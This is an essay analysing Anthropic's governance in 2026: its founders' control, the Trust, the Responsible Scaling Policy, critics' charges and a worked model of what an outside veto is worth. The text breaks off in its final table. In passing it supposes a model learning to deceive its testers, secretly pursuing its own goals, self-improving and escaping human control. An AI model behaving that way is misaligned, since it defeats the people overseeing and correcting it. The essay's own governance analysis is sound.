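# Safety-minded founders or formal checks: what Anthropic's safety rests on

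## The seven founders and the two kinds of safeguard

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It develops the Claude family of AI models, sells access to them, and researches how to make such models safe. Its introductory page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, calls it "an AI safety and research company". Seven former employees of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in January 2021. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, at a valuation that ABC News' *Who is Dario Amodei, the CEO of Anthropic?* (2026) put at well above $1.5 trillion.

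The founders think advanced AI could do catastrophic damage, but they build it. One reason, Time reported in 2024, is that they believe good safety research has to be done on world-leading models. So the company has to both keep up with its rivals and be careful, and these aims conflict in ordinary decisions. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, gave Time the example of a model that has just finished training. Releasing it sooner could earn the company more money by giving it longer on the market with the best model, but more testing lets the safety researchers be more confident that it is safe to release.

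At Anthropic, the founders will often settle conflicts like that one. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's stock-market prospectus that the seven will largely run it indefinitely. Some observers consider this the best news about Anthropic because they think the people in charge worry about the right things. Others think conviction is a fragile protection when nobody can overrule the people who hold it.

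### The founders and their posts

None of the seven has left. On 24 November, The Week's *Anthropic's multibillionaire founders* (2026) still described all of them as leading the company. Most of the positions in the table come from Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026), which listed them a month earlier. The last column roughly describes the work.

| Co-founder | Post in late 2026 | Kind of work |
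|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, member of the board | Running the company |
| Daniela Amodei | President, chair of the board | Running the company |
| Tom Brown | Chief compute officer | Computing power |
| Jared Kaplan | Chief science officer; Responsible Scaling Officer from October 2024 | Research and safety |
| Sam McCandlish | Chief architect | Training large models |
| Chris Olah | Head of interpretability research | Safety research |
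| Jack Clark | Head of the Anthropic Institute | AI's effects on society |

Kaplan may no longer be the Responsible Scaling Officer, the official charged with carrying out Anthropic's rules on dangerous models. The date for that post comes from Neuronfeed's *Jared Kaplan*, an entry in an online directory, and Lichtenberg gives only his science post. If Kaplan still holds both, one person has a senior part in the research that makes the models more capable and also oversees the safety assessments that precede each release.

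Olah is the only founder whose main job is clearly safety research. He works on interpretability, which tries to work out what goes on inside a model so that researchers don't have to judge it by its outputs alone. The work of Clark's institute is less directly related to safety. The other four founders run the company, secure its computing power or train its models. McCandlish moved from chief technology officer to the training role in October 2025, according to Neuronfeed's *Sam McCandlish*. A founder's post is a poor guide to their convictions. Dario Amodei, for example, holds no safety post but is well known for his public warnings about catastrophic risk.

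The founders all worked at OpenAI, but their backgrounds vary. Bilanz's *Die sieben Anthropic-Gründer, die kurz davor stehen, Multimilliardäre zu werden* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, lists two siblings, three people with doctorates, a former journalist and a university dropout among them. Dario Amodei has a doctorate in biophysics and helped lead the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two of the language models that came before ChatGPT. His sister Daniela studied English literature. Kaplan and McCandlish worked at OpenAI on "scaling laws", research showing that a model's performance improves predictably with size, data and computing power. This implied that anyone with enough money could build a much more capable model. Clark, the former journalist, is from Brighton in England.

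Ben Mann also came from OpenAI, has worked at Anthropic since its founding, and now co-leads its experimental arm. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. But he is not a member of the Founder LLC, the company through which the seven founders hold their controlling vote, and Anthropic uses "co-founders" in its prospectus only for those seven.

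The seven own nearly identical stakes of about 240 million shares each. CBS News (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are worth about $20 billion each*, estimates that each stake was worth about $20 billion at the offer price of $83 a share. The founders have promised to give most of this wealth away, although Lake (2026), in *British-born Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark is a multi-billionaire*, notes that Clark's 80% pledge is revocable.

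### Why they left OpenAI

The seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. The Information dates all seven departures to that year, while Time gives 2021, the year Anthropic was founded. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that they left partly because they were concerned that OpenAI, under its chief executive, Sam Altman, was becoming too focused on commercial products and giving less weight to safety research. The Week likewise reports that Dario Amodei left amid disagreements over how to develop AI safely. Neither account gives safety as the only reason.

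When the founders left OpenAI, it had a charter that committed the organisation and its staff to developing powerful AI safely. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice president for research, had written most of the text. OpenAI also had a nonprofit board with no duty to increase shareholders' profits. The founders evidently did not think these safeguards were enough.

Their departure supports either view of Anthropic. Perhaps a charter is worth little unless a company's leaders believe in it, in which case the remedy was to start a company led by believers. Or perhaps the charter failed because nobody was both able and willing to enforce it, in which case a company led by believers has the same weakness, even with better leaders. The founders seem to have drawn something from both lessons. They kept the leadership among themselves, and they also gave the new company an unusual legal structure,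 though investors usually advise founders to innovate on the product and leave the structure alone.

### Family ties

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chair of its board, Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister. Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, also works there. He joined in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff", reporting to Kaplan, and Anthropic confirmed to Mathews and Goldman that he was working on the Responsible Scaling Policy and on planning for highly advanced AI. He still had a financial interest in the company in autumn 2026, when his wife's declared holding included about 264,500 of his options and stock units.

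Before that, Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that counts the dangers of advanced AI among its main concerns. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, including when the Anthropic group left. While he and Daniela were engaged, they lived with Dario Amodei.

These close ties rule out independence. Karnofsky is married to one founder and has helped to shape the company's main safety rules, and he reported to another founder, who was also the official responsible for carrying them out. This doesn't suggest that he is bad at the job, and few people had thought about it for longer. Close ties may even make it easier to tell a chief executive something unwelcome.

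### The legal form, the Trust and the safety policy

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' profit, the interests of the people affected and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Israel called the arrangement "a flexibility, not a mandate." It makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who put safety before profit, but he knew of no way for the public to sue directors who don't.

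The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. It has up to five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. The founders decided to set it up in 2023 because the company's legal form had left open who should sit on the board. Recent appointees are Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs. Kahn (2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October 2026 in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

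Anthropic wrote and published the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of rules on how to assess a model for dangerous capabilities and which safeguards those capabilities require. Anthropic can also revise the policy.

### Leaders who want safety, and people who can overrule them

One kind of safeguard is a leader who wants safety. Such a leader will hold back a product without being forced to, hire people who look for problems, and listen when they find some. This protection depends on what the leader cares about, and it works even in situations that no rule covers.

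The other kind is a formal check, a written power held by someone other than the decision-maker to block, reverse or punish a decision. It does not depend on the leader's good intentions. In the foreword to Anthropic's Public Benefit Report (2026), Daniela Amodei claimed significant progress on the company's mission and added that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Publishing evidence, as the report does, partly addresses this concern, but a reader who finds the evidence unconvincing still cannot stop anything the company does.

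Much of what looks like a check at Anthropic doesn't meet this definition. The public benefit form mainly allows directors to be careful if they already want to be, and does little to restrain those who don't. The RSP's rules are a formal check only where someone other than the people they bind can enforce them. The Trust fits the definition better because it can remove directors. When Anthropic (2026) announced Bernanke's appointment, it described the Trust as "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Mowshowitz is less impressed and thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety in particular.

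Formal power, which is what the documents allow a body to do, also differs from practical influence, which is what it can bring about. OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss Altman in November 2023, but after pressure from investors and staff he was back within five days. Influence can also exceed formal power. The title "member of technical staff" carries no evident power to block anything, but someone with that title who works on the safety policy and once lived with the chief executive may well have more influence than some directors.

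### How a safeguard can fail

Drift is a gradual weakening of leaders' commitment to safety under the influence of money, competition or habit. It can happen without any decision that anyone would recognise as a betrayal. For example, a company might shorten testing a little because a rival has just released something, and when nothing bad happens, the shorter period becomes normal. The founders' complaint about OpenAI was roughly that it had drifted. Formal checks are meant to catch drift because people whose commitment is fading are badly placed to notice it. Seven founders can watch one another, which is better than one founder alone, but they own the same stock and face the same competitors, so they may well drift together. Trustees without shares are at least free of the financial pull, though they can still get used to gradual changes.

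An honest error is a dangerous decision by leaders who still care about safety but judge wrongly. They might read a reassuring test result as proof that a model is harmless, or overestimate the benefit of keeping up with rivals. Wanting safety helps up to a point, since people who want it fund research that finds mistakes. But it cannot correct a mistake that the leaders share, and leaders who think of themselves as the careful ones may be slower to suspect one.

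Formal checks should therefore catch honest error as well as drift, though catching error demands more of them. Whoever has the power to block a decision must see the evidence directly and be able to interpret it, because a trustee who learns about a model only from the people who have misjudged it will probably misjudge it too. This is the argument for embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have nearly the same access to an AI company as an employee. They can see the evidence, but unless they can also block a decision, they depend on someone else to act on it.

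The last way to fail is replacement, in which the people who cared about safety lose their positions and others inherit their power. Which safeguard helps depends on how they are replaced. If investors want to push out a chief executive who keeps delaying products, the founders' control of the company is the defence, and a special share secures that control. Their ordinary stock would not be enough, because on ABC News' figures each founder was expected to keep about 3.2% of the voting common shares after the listing, or a little over a fifth for all seven together.

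If the founders retire, fall ill or quarrel, Anthropic loses their convictions, and only an institution that outlasts them can protect safety. Dina reports that Anthropic's filing lets the founders confidentially name ranked successors. This extends the founders' judgement to the choice of who follows them, but outsiders can't assess the people chosen. The two safeguards also conflict. A body strong enough to remove a founder whose commitment to safety has weakened could also remove one who is still committed, and giving founders enough control to resist impatient investors would protect them whether or not they were careful.

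## The case for relying on the founders

In a 2025 online discussion, a critic said the Long-Term Benefit Trust was not reassuring. The critic thought the Trust's appointees to Anthropic's board knew too little about AI safety and spent too little time on the job. But the critic still considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. The critic credited Dario Amodei and the other executives for this, not the Trust.

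The critic added that being the best of these companies was not a very demanding standard. The judgement also rested partly on personal connections and private knowledge. These may provide good evidence about the founders, but an outsider can't inspect it and has to trust someone who trusts them. A defender of the Trust in the same discussion also trusted the current leaders, but still wanted a binding mechanism for when the stakes are higher and other people are in charge.

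Anthropic similarly wrote in its prospectus that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The company also counts its culture among its core advantages. *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters story in Ya Libnan, quotes the company's description of a "low-ego, truth-seeking environment" in which capability and safety reinforce each other.

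A company selling shares would probably write this whether or not it was true. The part about capability and safety is also in tension with the claim about stewards. If capability and safety always reinforced each other, any leader who wanted the best product would end up with a safe one, and it would hardly matter who ran the company. Relying on these seven founders makes sense only if capability and safety sometimes conflict and the founders settle those conflicts better than other executives would.

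### Leaders who don't have to be forced

Suppose a researcher at an AI company notices a model doing something strange that no policy mentions. If the managers care mainly about the launch date, the researcher has to find a rule that the behaviour breaks and then someone with the authority to enforce it. If the chief executive already worries about such behaviour, the researcher only has to send a message. The researcher and the chief executive may still argue about how serious the result is, but not about whether safety matters.

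The founders' supporters can point to choices that no outsider forced Anthropic to make. The company wrote in its filing that it had decided against image and video generation models, which it called commercially attractive, "in order to direct our compute toward our research and safety priorities". It also limited access to Mythos Preview, which was unusually capable at cybersecurity.

All this depends on the founders keeping their convictions when safety hurts the business, and outsiders will find it hard to tell how much they gave up in a given choice. Anthropic may not have given up much by skipping image generation. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* reports that, according to Amodei, most of the company's revenue came from other businesses using its models, so a purely commercial Anthropic might have skipped it too. And "research and safety priorities" covers research that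 makes models more capable as well as research that makes them safer.

Mowshowitz raises a more serious doubt. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger of AI in its prospectus, along with its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also thinks the core of its business plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Many people who worry about AI consider self-improvement one of the most dangerous things a company could attempt. The founders could reply that a prospectus is for investors and that they are more careful in practice than it suggests. That may be true, but outsiders would then have to give less weight to what the company tells its shareholders.

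### Early evidence and quick decisions

The founders can learn about a worrying result while a model is still training, and several of them know enough to judge it themselves. Trustees get written reports before a release, and someone else decides what goes in them. If a half-trained model shows signs of learning to deceive its testers, a founder could stop the training run that afternoon. A body that meets every few weeks could not act that quickly, and some harms are hard to undo by the time it meets.

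Relying on the founders works only if bad news reaches them and they read it correctly. They have more information than any trustee, but they also have more incentive to judge a result harmless. Someone who has spent months on a model and knows when a rival will launch may make an honest mistake and see a fixable flaw where an outsider would see a reason to stop. Technical skill only partly protects against this, because skilled people are also good at explaining away results they don't like.

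If the founders can halt a training run in an afternoon, they can probably approve something risky just as fast, before anyone outside the company has time to object. The critic of the Trust thought the staff's strong loyalty was a major source of Amodei's power. Loyal employees will act quickly on an order to stop, but they may be slower to tell a leader they admire that he is wrong.

### Hiring, budgets and priorities

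The people who run an AI company decide over several years which researchers to hire to look for flaws in its models and how much computing power to give them. By the time a model is ready for release, those decisions have largely determined how much anyone knows about its dangers. A trustee with a veto could stop the release, but would have to rely on whatever evidence the earlier research had produced.

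This is probably the best argument for relying on the founders, because no formal check does the same thing. When teams compete for computing power, Olah, as a founder, can argue for his field, interpretability. The founders can also spend on safety outside the company. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. The company also had plenty of money, since Mowshowitz calculated from the prospectus that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

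But the founders can only set priorities for resources they haven't already committed. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the filing shows $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and expected it to need more. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, and at that rate the leases alone would take up more than six years of revenue.

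Revenue is growing fast, so the real burden is probably much lighter. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. But the commitments make sense only if the growth continues, and Anthropic grows largely by releasing better models. A founder who wants to slow down in 2028 will have to do it while Anthropic is paying these bills. No investor imposed the commitments. Because the founders control budgets, they can give up some of their later freedom, and they seem to have done so.

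### Do seven founders count as seven judgements?

Founder control of a large technology company often means control by one person. The Reuters story contrasts Anthropic with SpaceX, where Elon Musk holds the power. At Anthropic, a majority of the seven founders directs the controlling share, so Dario and Daniela Amodei would need two more founders on their side. Without a majority, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). So if one founder's commitment to safety fades, the others can outvote that person, and they understand the subject better than most outside directors would.

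How much a group like this improves on one person depends on whether its members make the same mistakes. If each founder had a one in five chance of misjudging a hard question, and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority of the seven would be wrong only about 3% of the time. If they always made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong 20% of the time, the same as one founder alone. If they always agreed on half of the questions and judged the rest independently, the majority would be wrong about 12% of the time, which removes half the benefit of having seven people. The one in five figure is invented, but any similar figure gives the same pattern.

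The founders have similar backgrounds, which makes them prone to the same mistakes. They share a history at OpenAI, and some met more than a decade ago. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff also have close ties to effective altruism. So they have probably read and been convinced by the same arguments about AI risk.

An outsider can learn almost nothing from the founders' agreement on some questions. Anthropic exists because its founders thought it better for careful people to build powerful AI than to leave it to others. That may be the most important opinion they share, but someone who rejected it would hardly have helped found the company, so the agreement of all seven is worth little more as evidence than one person's opinion.

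The founders do different jobs, so they see different evidence and could disagree on questions such as whether a particular test result is alarming. On such questions, their seven opinions probably count as several independent judgements, though fewer than seven.

The seven founders have stayed together for more than five years, which could mean either that they argue well or that they rarely disagree. Friendship probably makes it easier for them to tell each other in private that they are wrong, but harder to vote against each other afterwards. Leaving OpenAI showed that they would break with a leader as a group, but it is weak evidence that one of them would break with the other six. Their formal vote also covers only matters that go to shareholders, which normally don't include model releases, so a founder who disagrees with a release may have only persuasion to rely on.

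### Protection from investors

Anthropic's leaders had no extra votes before the company prepared to list its shares. Two people familiar with the plan said the new votes would help insulate the founders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. With 50.1% of the general vote, the founders can outvote investors who try to elect directors in favour of faster releases. Anthropic told buyers that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote, and that its structure could lead to decisions against their financial interests.

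The arrangement needn't be bad for investors. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have listed in the US since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may only mean that founders with good companies can demand more votes. The returns also have no bearing on safety. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, and there is no reason to think most of their founders wanted the extra votes for the sake of safety.

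Extra votes make Anthropic safer only if its shareholders would be less careful than its founders. That may usually be true, but at Meta some shareholders asked for more care and management could ignore them. Reuters reported that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholder activists who had tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. Anthropic's shareholders might one day ask for more testing and be ignored too.

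Like shareholders, large customers and employees who hold stock can press for speed. Customers can move to a competitor, and employees may leave if the stock price falls. The founders' votes can't stop either group from leaving.

### The pledges to give away 80%

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to philanthropic causes. Dario Amodei set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, according to Sataua's *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (2026). He offered it as a response to inequality rather than as a safety measure. He thought that people who grow rich from AI have a responsibility to deal with its economic consequences, and he feared a concentration of wealth "that will break society".

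The founders' plan to give away 80% of their wealth could still work as a safeguard, because founders who keep only a fifth of their shares have less to gain from rushing. Suppose that delaying a model takes $10 off the share price. A founder with 240 million shares loses $2.4 billion on paper, but $1.92 billion of that was going to charity anyway. The remaining $480 million may not matter much to someone so rich. Lake put Clark's wealth at $23.3 billion after the listing, which would leave him more than $4 billion after giving 80% away.

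The argument assumes that the founders will keep their pledges. Canelakes notes that Anthropic's filing describes these as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the timing, amounts and recipients undecided. A lock-up also restricts the founders' shares for up to a year after the prospectus of 18 November 2026, although it may release some after about six months. So for now they hold a great deal of stock, whatever they intend to do with it.

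The founders' pledges to give money away probably weaken greed, but even founders who are certain to keep them have a respectable reason to want a high share price. The Associated Press valued the pledges at $112 billion at the offer price, so a 10% fall would cost the founders' chosen causes about $11 billion. Someone who wants money for houses and boats may eventually have enough, but someone who believes that each donation saves lives, as people close to effective altruism often do, may never reach that point. Anthropic's own charitable fund gives the company a similar incentive, because the board may add another 2% of the company to the fund for every 50% rise in Anthropic's value above a set baseline.

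They also leave the founders' power intact. Sataua points out that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help direct the controlling vote. For people who sincerely fear AI, influence over how it develops may matter more than money, and they need a leading company to have much influence. According to the Big Technology profile, Amodei hopes Anthropic's growing weight will help him influence the industry's direction. The more strongly a founder believes this, the more reason they have to keep up with rivals.

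In February 2026, Amodei said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power was becoming concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). Eight months later, Anthropic filed to give him and six friends a majority of its general shareholder votes. This was a deliberate concentration of power, but he could fairly reply that someone had to hold those votes and that investors might have used them worse.

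## The case for checks the founders cannot override

Dario Amodei has made part of this case himself. Early in 2026 he wrote that ordinary corporate governance "is unlikely to be up to the task of governing AI companies". A political economist quotes the remark in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay about the constitution Anthropic published for Claude, which sets out how the model should behave. The political economist admires the document but thinks it resembles the promises of an absolute ruler with good values, not a constitution, because Anthropic wrote it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at any time.

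Someone who supports such checks can admire all seven founders and still want somebody to be able to stop them. The case is stronger without attacks on the founders' character, because a critic who calls them insincere has to prove it, and outsiders mostly can't.

### Outsiders cannot see conviction

A leader who fears AI will publish essays about its dangers, but so will a leader who finds it useful to look afraid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of sincere leaders and 90% of insincere ones would publish such an essay. Publication would then raise the odds that a leader is sincere by only about 6%. Giving something up for safety is stronger evidence. If 60% of sincere leaders would give up a profitable product for safety and only 20% of insincere ones would, doing so would triple the odds. But outsiders often can't tell how much a company gave up, as with Anthropic's decision to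 skip image generation.

In November 2025 a critic published a long online post accusing Anthropic's leaders of breaking or quietly dropping their promises. The post says, for example, that Amodei left two early investors believing that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. A writer who talked to Amodei in October 2022 understood that the company would release only second-best models. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as ahead of its rivals. Some employees later said that holding back had been a priority at the time, but never a commitment.

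A commentator listed six possible explanations, including listeners reading too much into Amodei's words, a real change of mind, and deliberate deception. An outsider has little hope of telling which is right.

Former employees might have helped, but some of Anthropic's severance agreements forbade them to criticise the company or to reveal that they had promised not to. Anthropic publicly dropped the practice in July 2024, after someone outside the company exposed it. McCandlish said that people who had signed were free to say so, and regretted that some agreements had been "unclear on this point". One person who had signed replied that the ban on mentioning the agreement had been very explicit.

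Another researcher objected that the post seemed written to lower trust in Anthropic rather than to work out what was happening there. The researcher also argued that calling a company untrustworthy means little without a standard of comparison, such as other AI companies, and that leaders who contradict their old statements may have changed their minds. These are good objections to the post's verdict, but they weaken the case for formal checks less, because that case requires only that outsiders can't tell a change of mind from a broken promise.

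The founders' defenders have a better reply, which is that insiders would notice a deception. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, and some had already quit OpenAI in protest, so one commentator thought a coordinated deception could hardly survive among them. That seems right, but current staff's confidence is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who lose confidence tend to leave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned over safety in September 2026, joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

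### Money and competition can change leaders' minds

The 2025 post points out that Anthropic's leaders kept changing their minds in the same direction. If they were only learning about the world, some changes should have made the company more cautious and others less. But in the post's examples, nearly every change made Anthropic more like its competitors. If eight changes were independent and each was equally likely to go either way, the chance that all eight would make the company less cautious is 1 in 256.

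But the changes probably aren't independent. If the founders learned that rivals would not slow down regardless of what Anthropic did, that alone could reasonably alter many later decisions. The critic also chose the examples. So the pattern suggests steady pressure but doesn't show whether the founders gave in to it or responded sensibly. The founders may not know either, since drift is hard for insiders to notice.

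The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, made a similar charge on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Their main complaint is about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. They write that Anthropic warns it could concentrate power and escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

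The organisers gave more detail in the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) and related material. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that they object to Anthropic warning the public about self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. They also cite the company's February 2026 decision to remove its unilateral pause commitments from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

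More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the economist Oliver Hart, who won a Nobel prize partly for work on who should have control when a contract doesn't say what to do. Some signers want a pause in AI development, while another, Guillaume Verdon, founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

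The signers are varied enough that it is hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction. But most of them have probably seen no more of Anthropic's internal decisions than any newspaper reader, so a thousand signatures represent far fewer than a thousand independent findings. The signers would also work poorly together as overseers because, although they agree that Anthropic has too much power, some would block nearly every new model and others would block almost none.

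The signers don't all have the same fault in mind. Dan Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety, described a kind of drift when he warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". The physicist Max Tegmark alleged hypocrisy. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he accused Anthropic's executives of having "two faces", one for the public and one for investors. A veto held by someone else would help in either case, so outsiders can want a formal check without deciding who is right.

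The Future of Life Institute notes that Amodei wrote in September 2026 that self-improvement should be pursued "very carefully, if at all". A month later, Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that Claude was writing over 90% of its own code. The company added that it might "imminently" meet its own policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Disclosing this in a public filing suggests that Anthropic isn't being hypocritical, but it doesn't slow anything down, and Anthropic has no visible mechanism that could lead it to decide against pursuing self-improvement.

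In a general defence of the company, Anthropic's spokesperson told Nolan that it wants "a race to the top on safety", in which it shows that a careful company can succeed commercially and rivals then compete to be careful too. The spokesperson added that Anthropic remains true to its vision. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people.

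The founders could reply that keeping up with less careful rivals, and so keeping some influence over them, was always part of the plan. That may well be true, but the same argument would apply at almost any speed or level of danger, so the founders can't use it to decide when to stop. In 2023 Anthropic promised to sound the alarm if the evidence suggested that safety methods could not prevent a catastrophe. The 2025 post found no published account of what evidence would be enough. Someone without shares in Anthropic could insist that the company specify this before the evidence arrives, when the founders have less reason to resist.

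### Like-minded people make the same mistakes

Anthropic's founders made some of their most consequential decisions before they started the company. Another critic's history of their work at OpenAI describes how they helped scale up language models by training ever larger ones on more data with more computing power. Four of the seven, Dario Amodei, Brown, Kaplan and McCandlish, co-wrote the 2020 paper on scaling laws. It also takes four founders to direct the group's controlling vote at Anthropic.

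The critic considers three reasons that people gave at the time for thinking this work responsible:

- Someone else would soon have scaled up language models anyway.
- A careful group that got there first could make the models safe before releasing them.
- Using the available computing power early would prevent a more sudden jump later.

The critic disputes all three. Google had invented the underlying design but was slow to invest heavily in large language models before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI delayed releasing the code of GPT-2 by about nine months, but it sold access to GPT-3 sooner than Amodei had intended. Each publication also showed competitors what was possible. In the critic's view, people who sincerely cared about safety started the race they now say prevents them from slowing down.

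If the critic is right, this was an honest error that the group made together. Some colleagues at OpenAI had argued for scaling more gradually, but Amodei had the support of other leaders and none of the doubters could stop him. However, nobody can observe what would have happened if Amodei's team had refused, and an Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 thought that many of the critic's factual claims were wrong. Another reader argued that if everyone who worried about AI had stayed away from this research, the people left to do it would have cared less about the risks, and the small delay would not have been worth that.

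It is also hard to say who would have blocked GPT-3 in 2020. Few people outside a handful of companies understood what scaling would lead to, and an ordinary board might have seen an expensive experiment and approved it. Founders who make the same mistakes as each other need a checker who makes different ones and knows enough to form an opinion.

One AI safety researcher thought Anthropic's leaders were much less concerned than he was about models secretly pursuing goals of their own. Tests for this will probably give ambiguous results, and he expected the leaders to be much more willing than he would be to go on to build something more powerful. He added that this had nothing to do with their honesty. If all seven founders underestimate the danger, a vote among them won't correct the mistake.

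Anthropic's staff disagree with one another about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, has put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Such disagreement makes it more likely that someone will notice a mistake. But people like Hubinger can only try to persuade the founders, and the political economist points to the Challenger disaster and the Boeing 737 MAX as cases where managers overruled or ignored employees who had seen the problem.

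### A safeguard that leaves with the founders

Frederick the Great of Prussia believed in religious tolerance, abolished torture and corresponded with Voltaire. The political economist uses him as a warning, because nothing bound his successors to his values when he died. Prussia then grew complacent, and Napoleon destroyed its army within weeks.

This account is a little too neat, since armies lose battles for many reasons and a parliament might not have saved Prussia. England is a better example. Before 1688, its kings often changed the terms of their loans, so lenders charged them high interest. Afterwards, kings needed Parliament's consent for major changes to taxes or loans. Parliament could credibly threaten to remove a king who broke this bargain, and it funded the state if he kept it. The arrangement lasted because both sides had reasons to keep it, whoever was on the throne.

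Anthropic's seven founders can name their successors but can't make them keep the founders' values, whereas a formal check would outlast all seven. The most convincing reply is that the most dangerous decisions may come too soon for this to matter. Amodei wrote in early 2026 that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". If he is right, those decisions will come within a few years, while he and the others are probably still in charge, and an institution that takes ten years to mature would be little use.

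But founders can leave suddenly, and a short timetable is also a reason to set up formal checks quickly. The political economist thinks the checks have to be in place before a company has very powerful AI, because the company may then be able to outmanoeuvre regulators and competitors. A company that waits until its leaders change would also be asking the new ones to restrain themselves.

### Trusting the leaders and wanting to bind them

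Some people, like the defender of the Trust in the earlier online discussion, trust the founders but still want a binding mechanism. This position is coherent because leaders who care about safety are the most likely to accept a real check, while leaders whose commitment has faded will find reasons to refuse one. So the more someone trusts the present founders, the more promising it is to ask them for a check now.

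The employee who joined in 2021 wrote down personal grounds for quitting before joining, and did so again when issues such as the Trust came up. The list includes a severe or wilful violation of the Responsible Scaling Policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Trust without a good replacement. The employee also resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. Writing this down in advance is a sensible defence against drift, since the employee would have to justify departing from it later, when they had more stock and more friends at the company.

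But nothing obliges Anthropic to act when an employee resigns. If hundreds of researchers quit together, the founders would have to listen, because the researchers would be hard to replace. One resignation can bring publicity, as Coxon's did, but it also leaves the company with one fewer worried person. The lines can also become unclear. Another participant asked how the company could wilfully violate a policy that it could first rewrite by the proper procedure. Outsiders who rely on the policy face the same problem.

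### What a veto is worth

Giving someone a veto is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than it causes. For a decision that the founders want to go ahead with, a simple formula is

W = p × H − q × C

Here W is the value of the veto, p is the chance that the founders are wrong to go ahead and the checker stops them, and H is the harm this avoids. q is the chance that the founders are right to go ahead but the checker stops them anyway, and C is the resulting loss.

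The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the founders are wrong about 10% of the risky models they want to release. A bad release does 100 units of harm, and wrongly blocking a good one does 10. A checker with a veto examines the evidence directly and catches 60% of the bad releases, so it blocks a bad release in 6% of decisions (p). It also blocks 10% of the good ones, which is 9% of decisions (q). On average, the veto prevents 6 units of harm per decision and causes 0.9, for a net benefit of 5.1 units.

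If the checker sees only what the founders choose to report, the checker will usually agree with them even when they are wrong. The table also includes a suspicious checker, who knows the reports may mislead and blocks one release in ten without being able to tell which are bad.

| Checker | Bad releases caught | Good releases blocked | Worth of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines the evidence directly | 60% | 10% | 5.1 |
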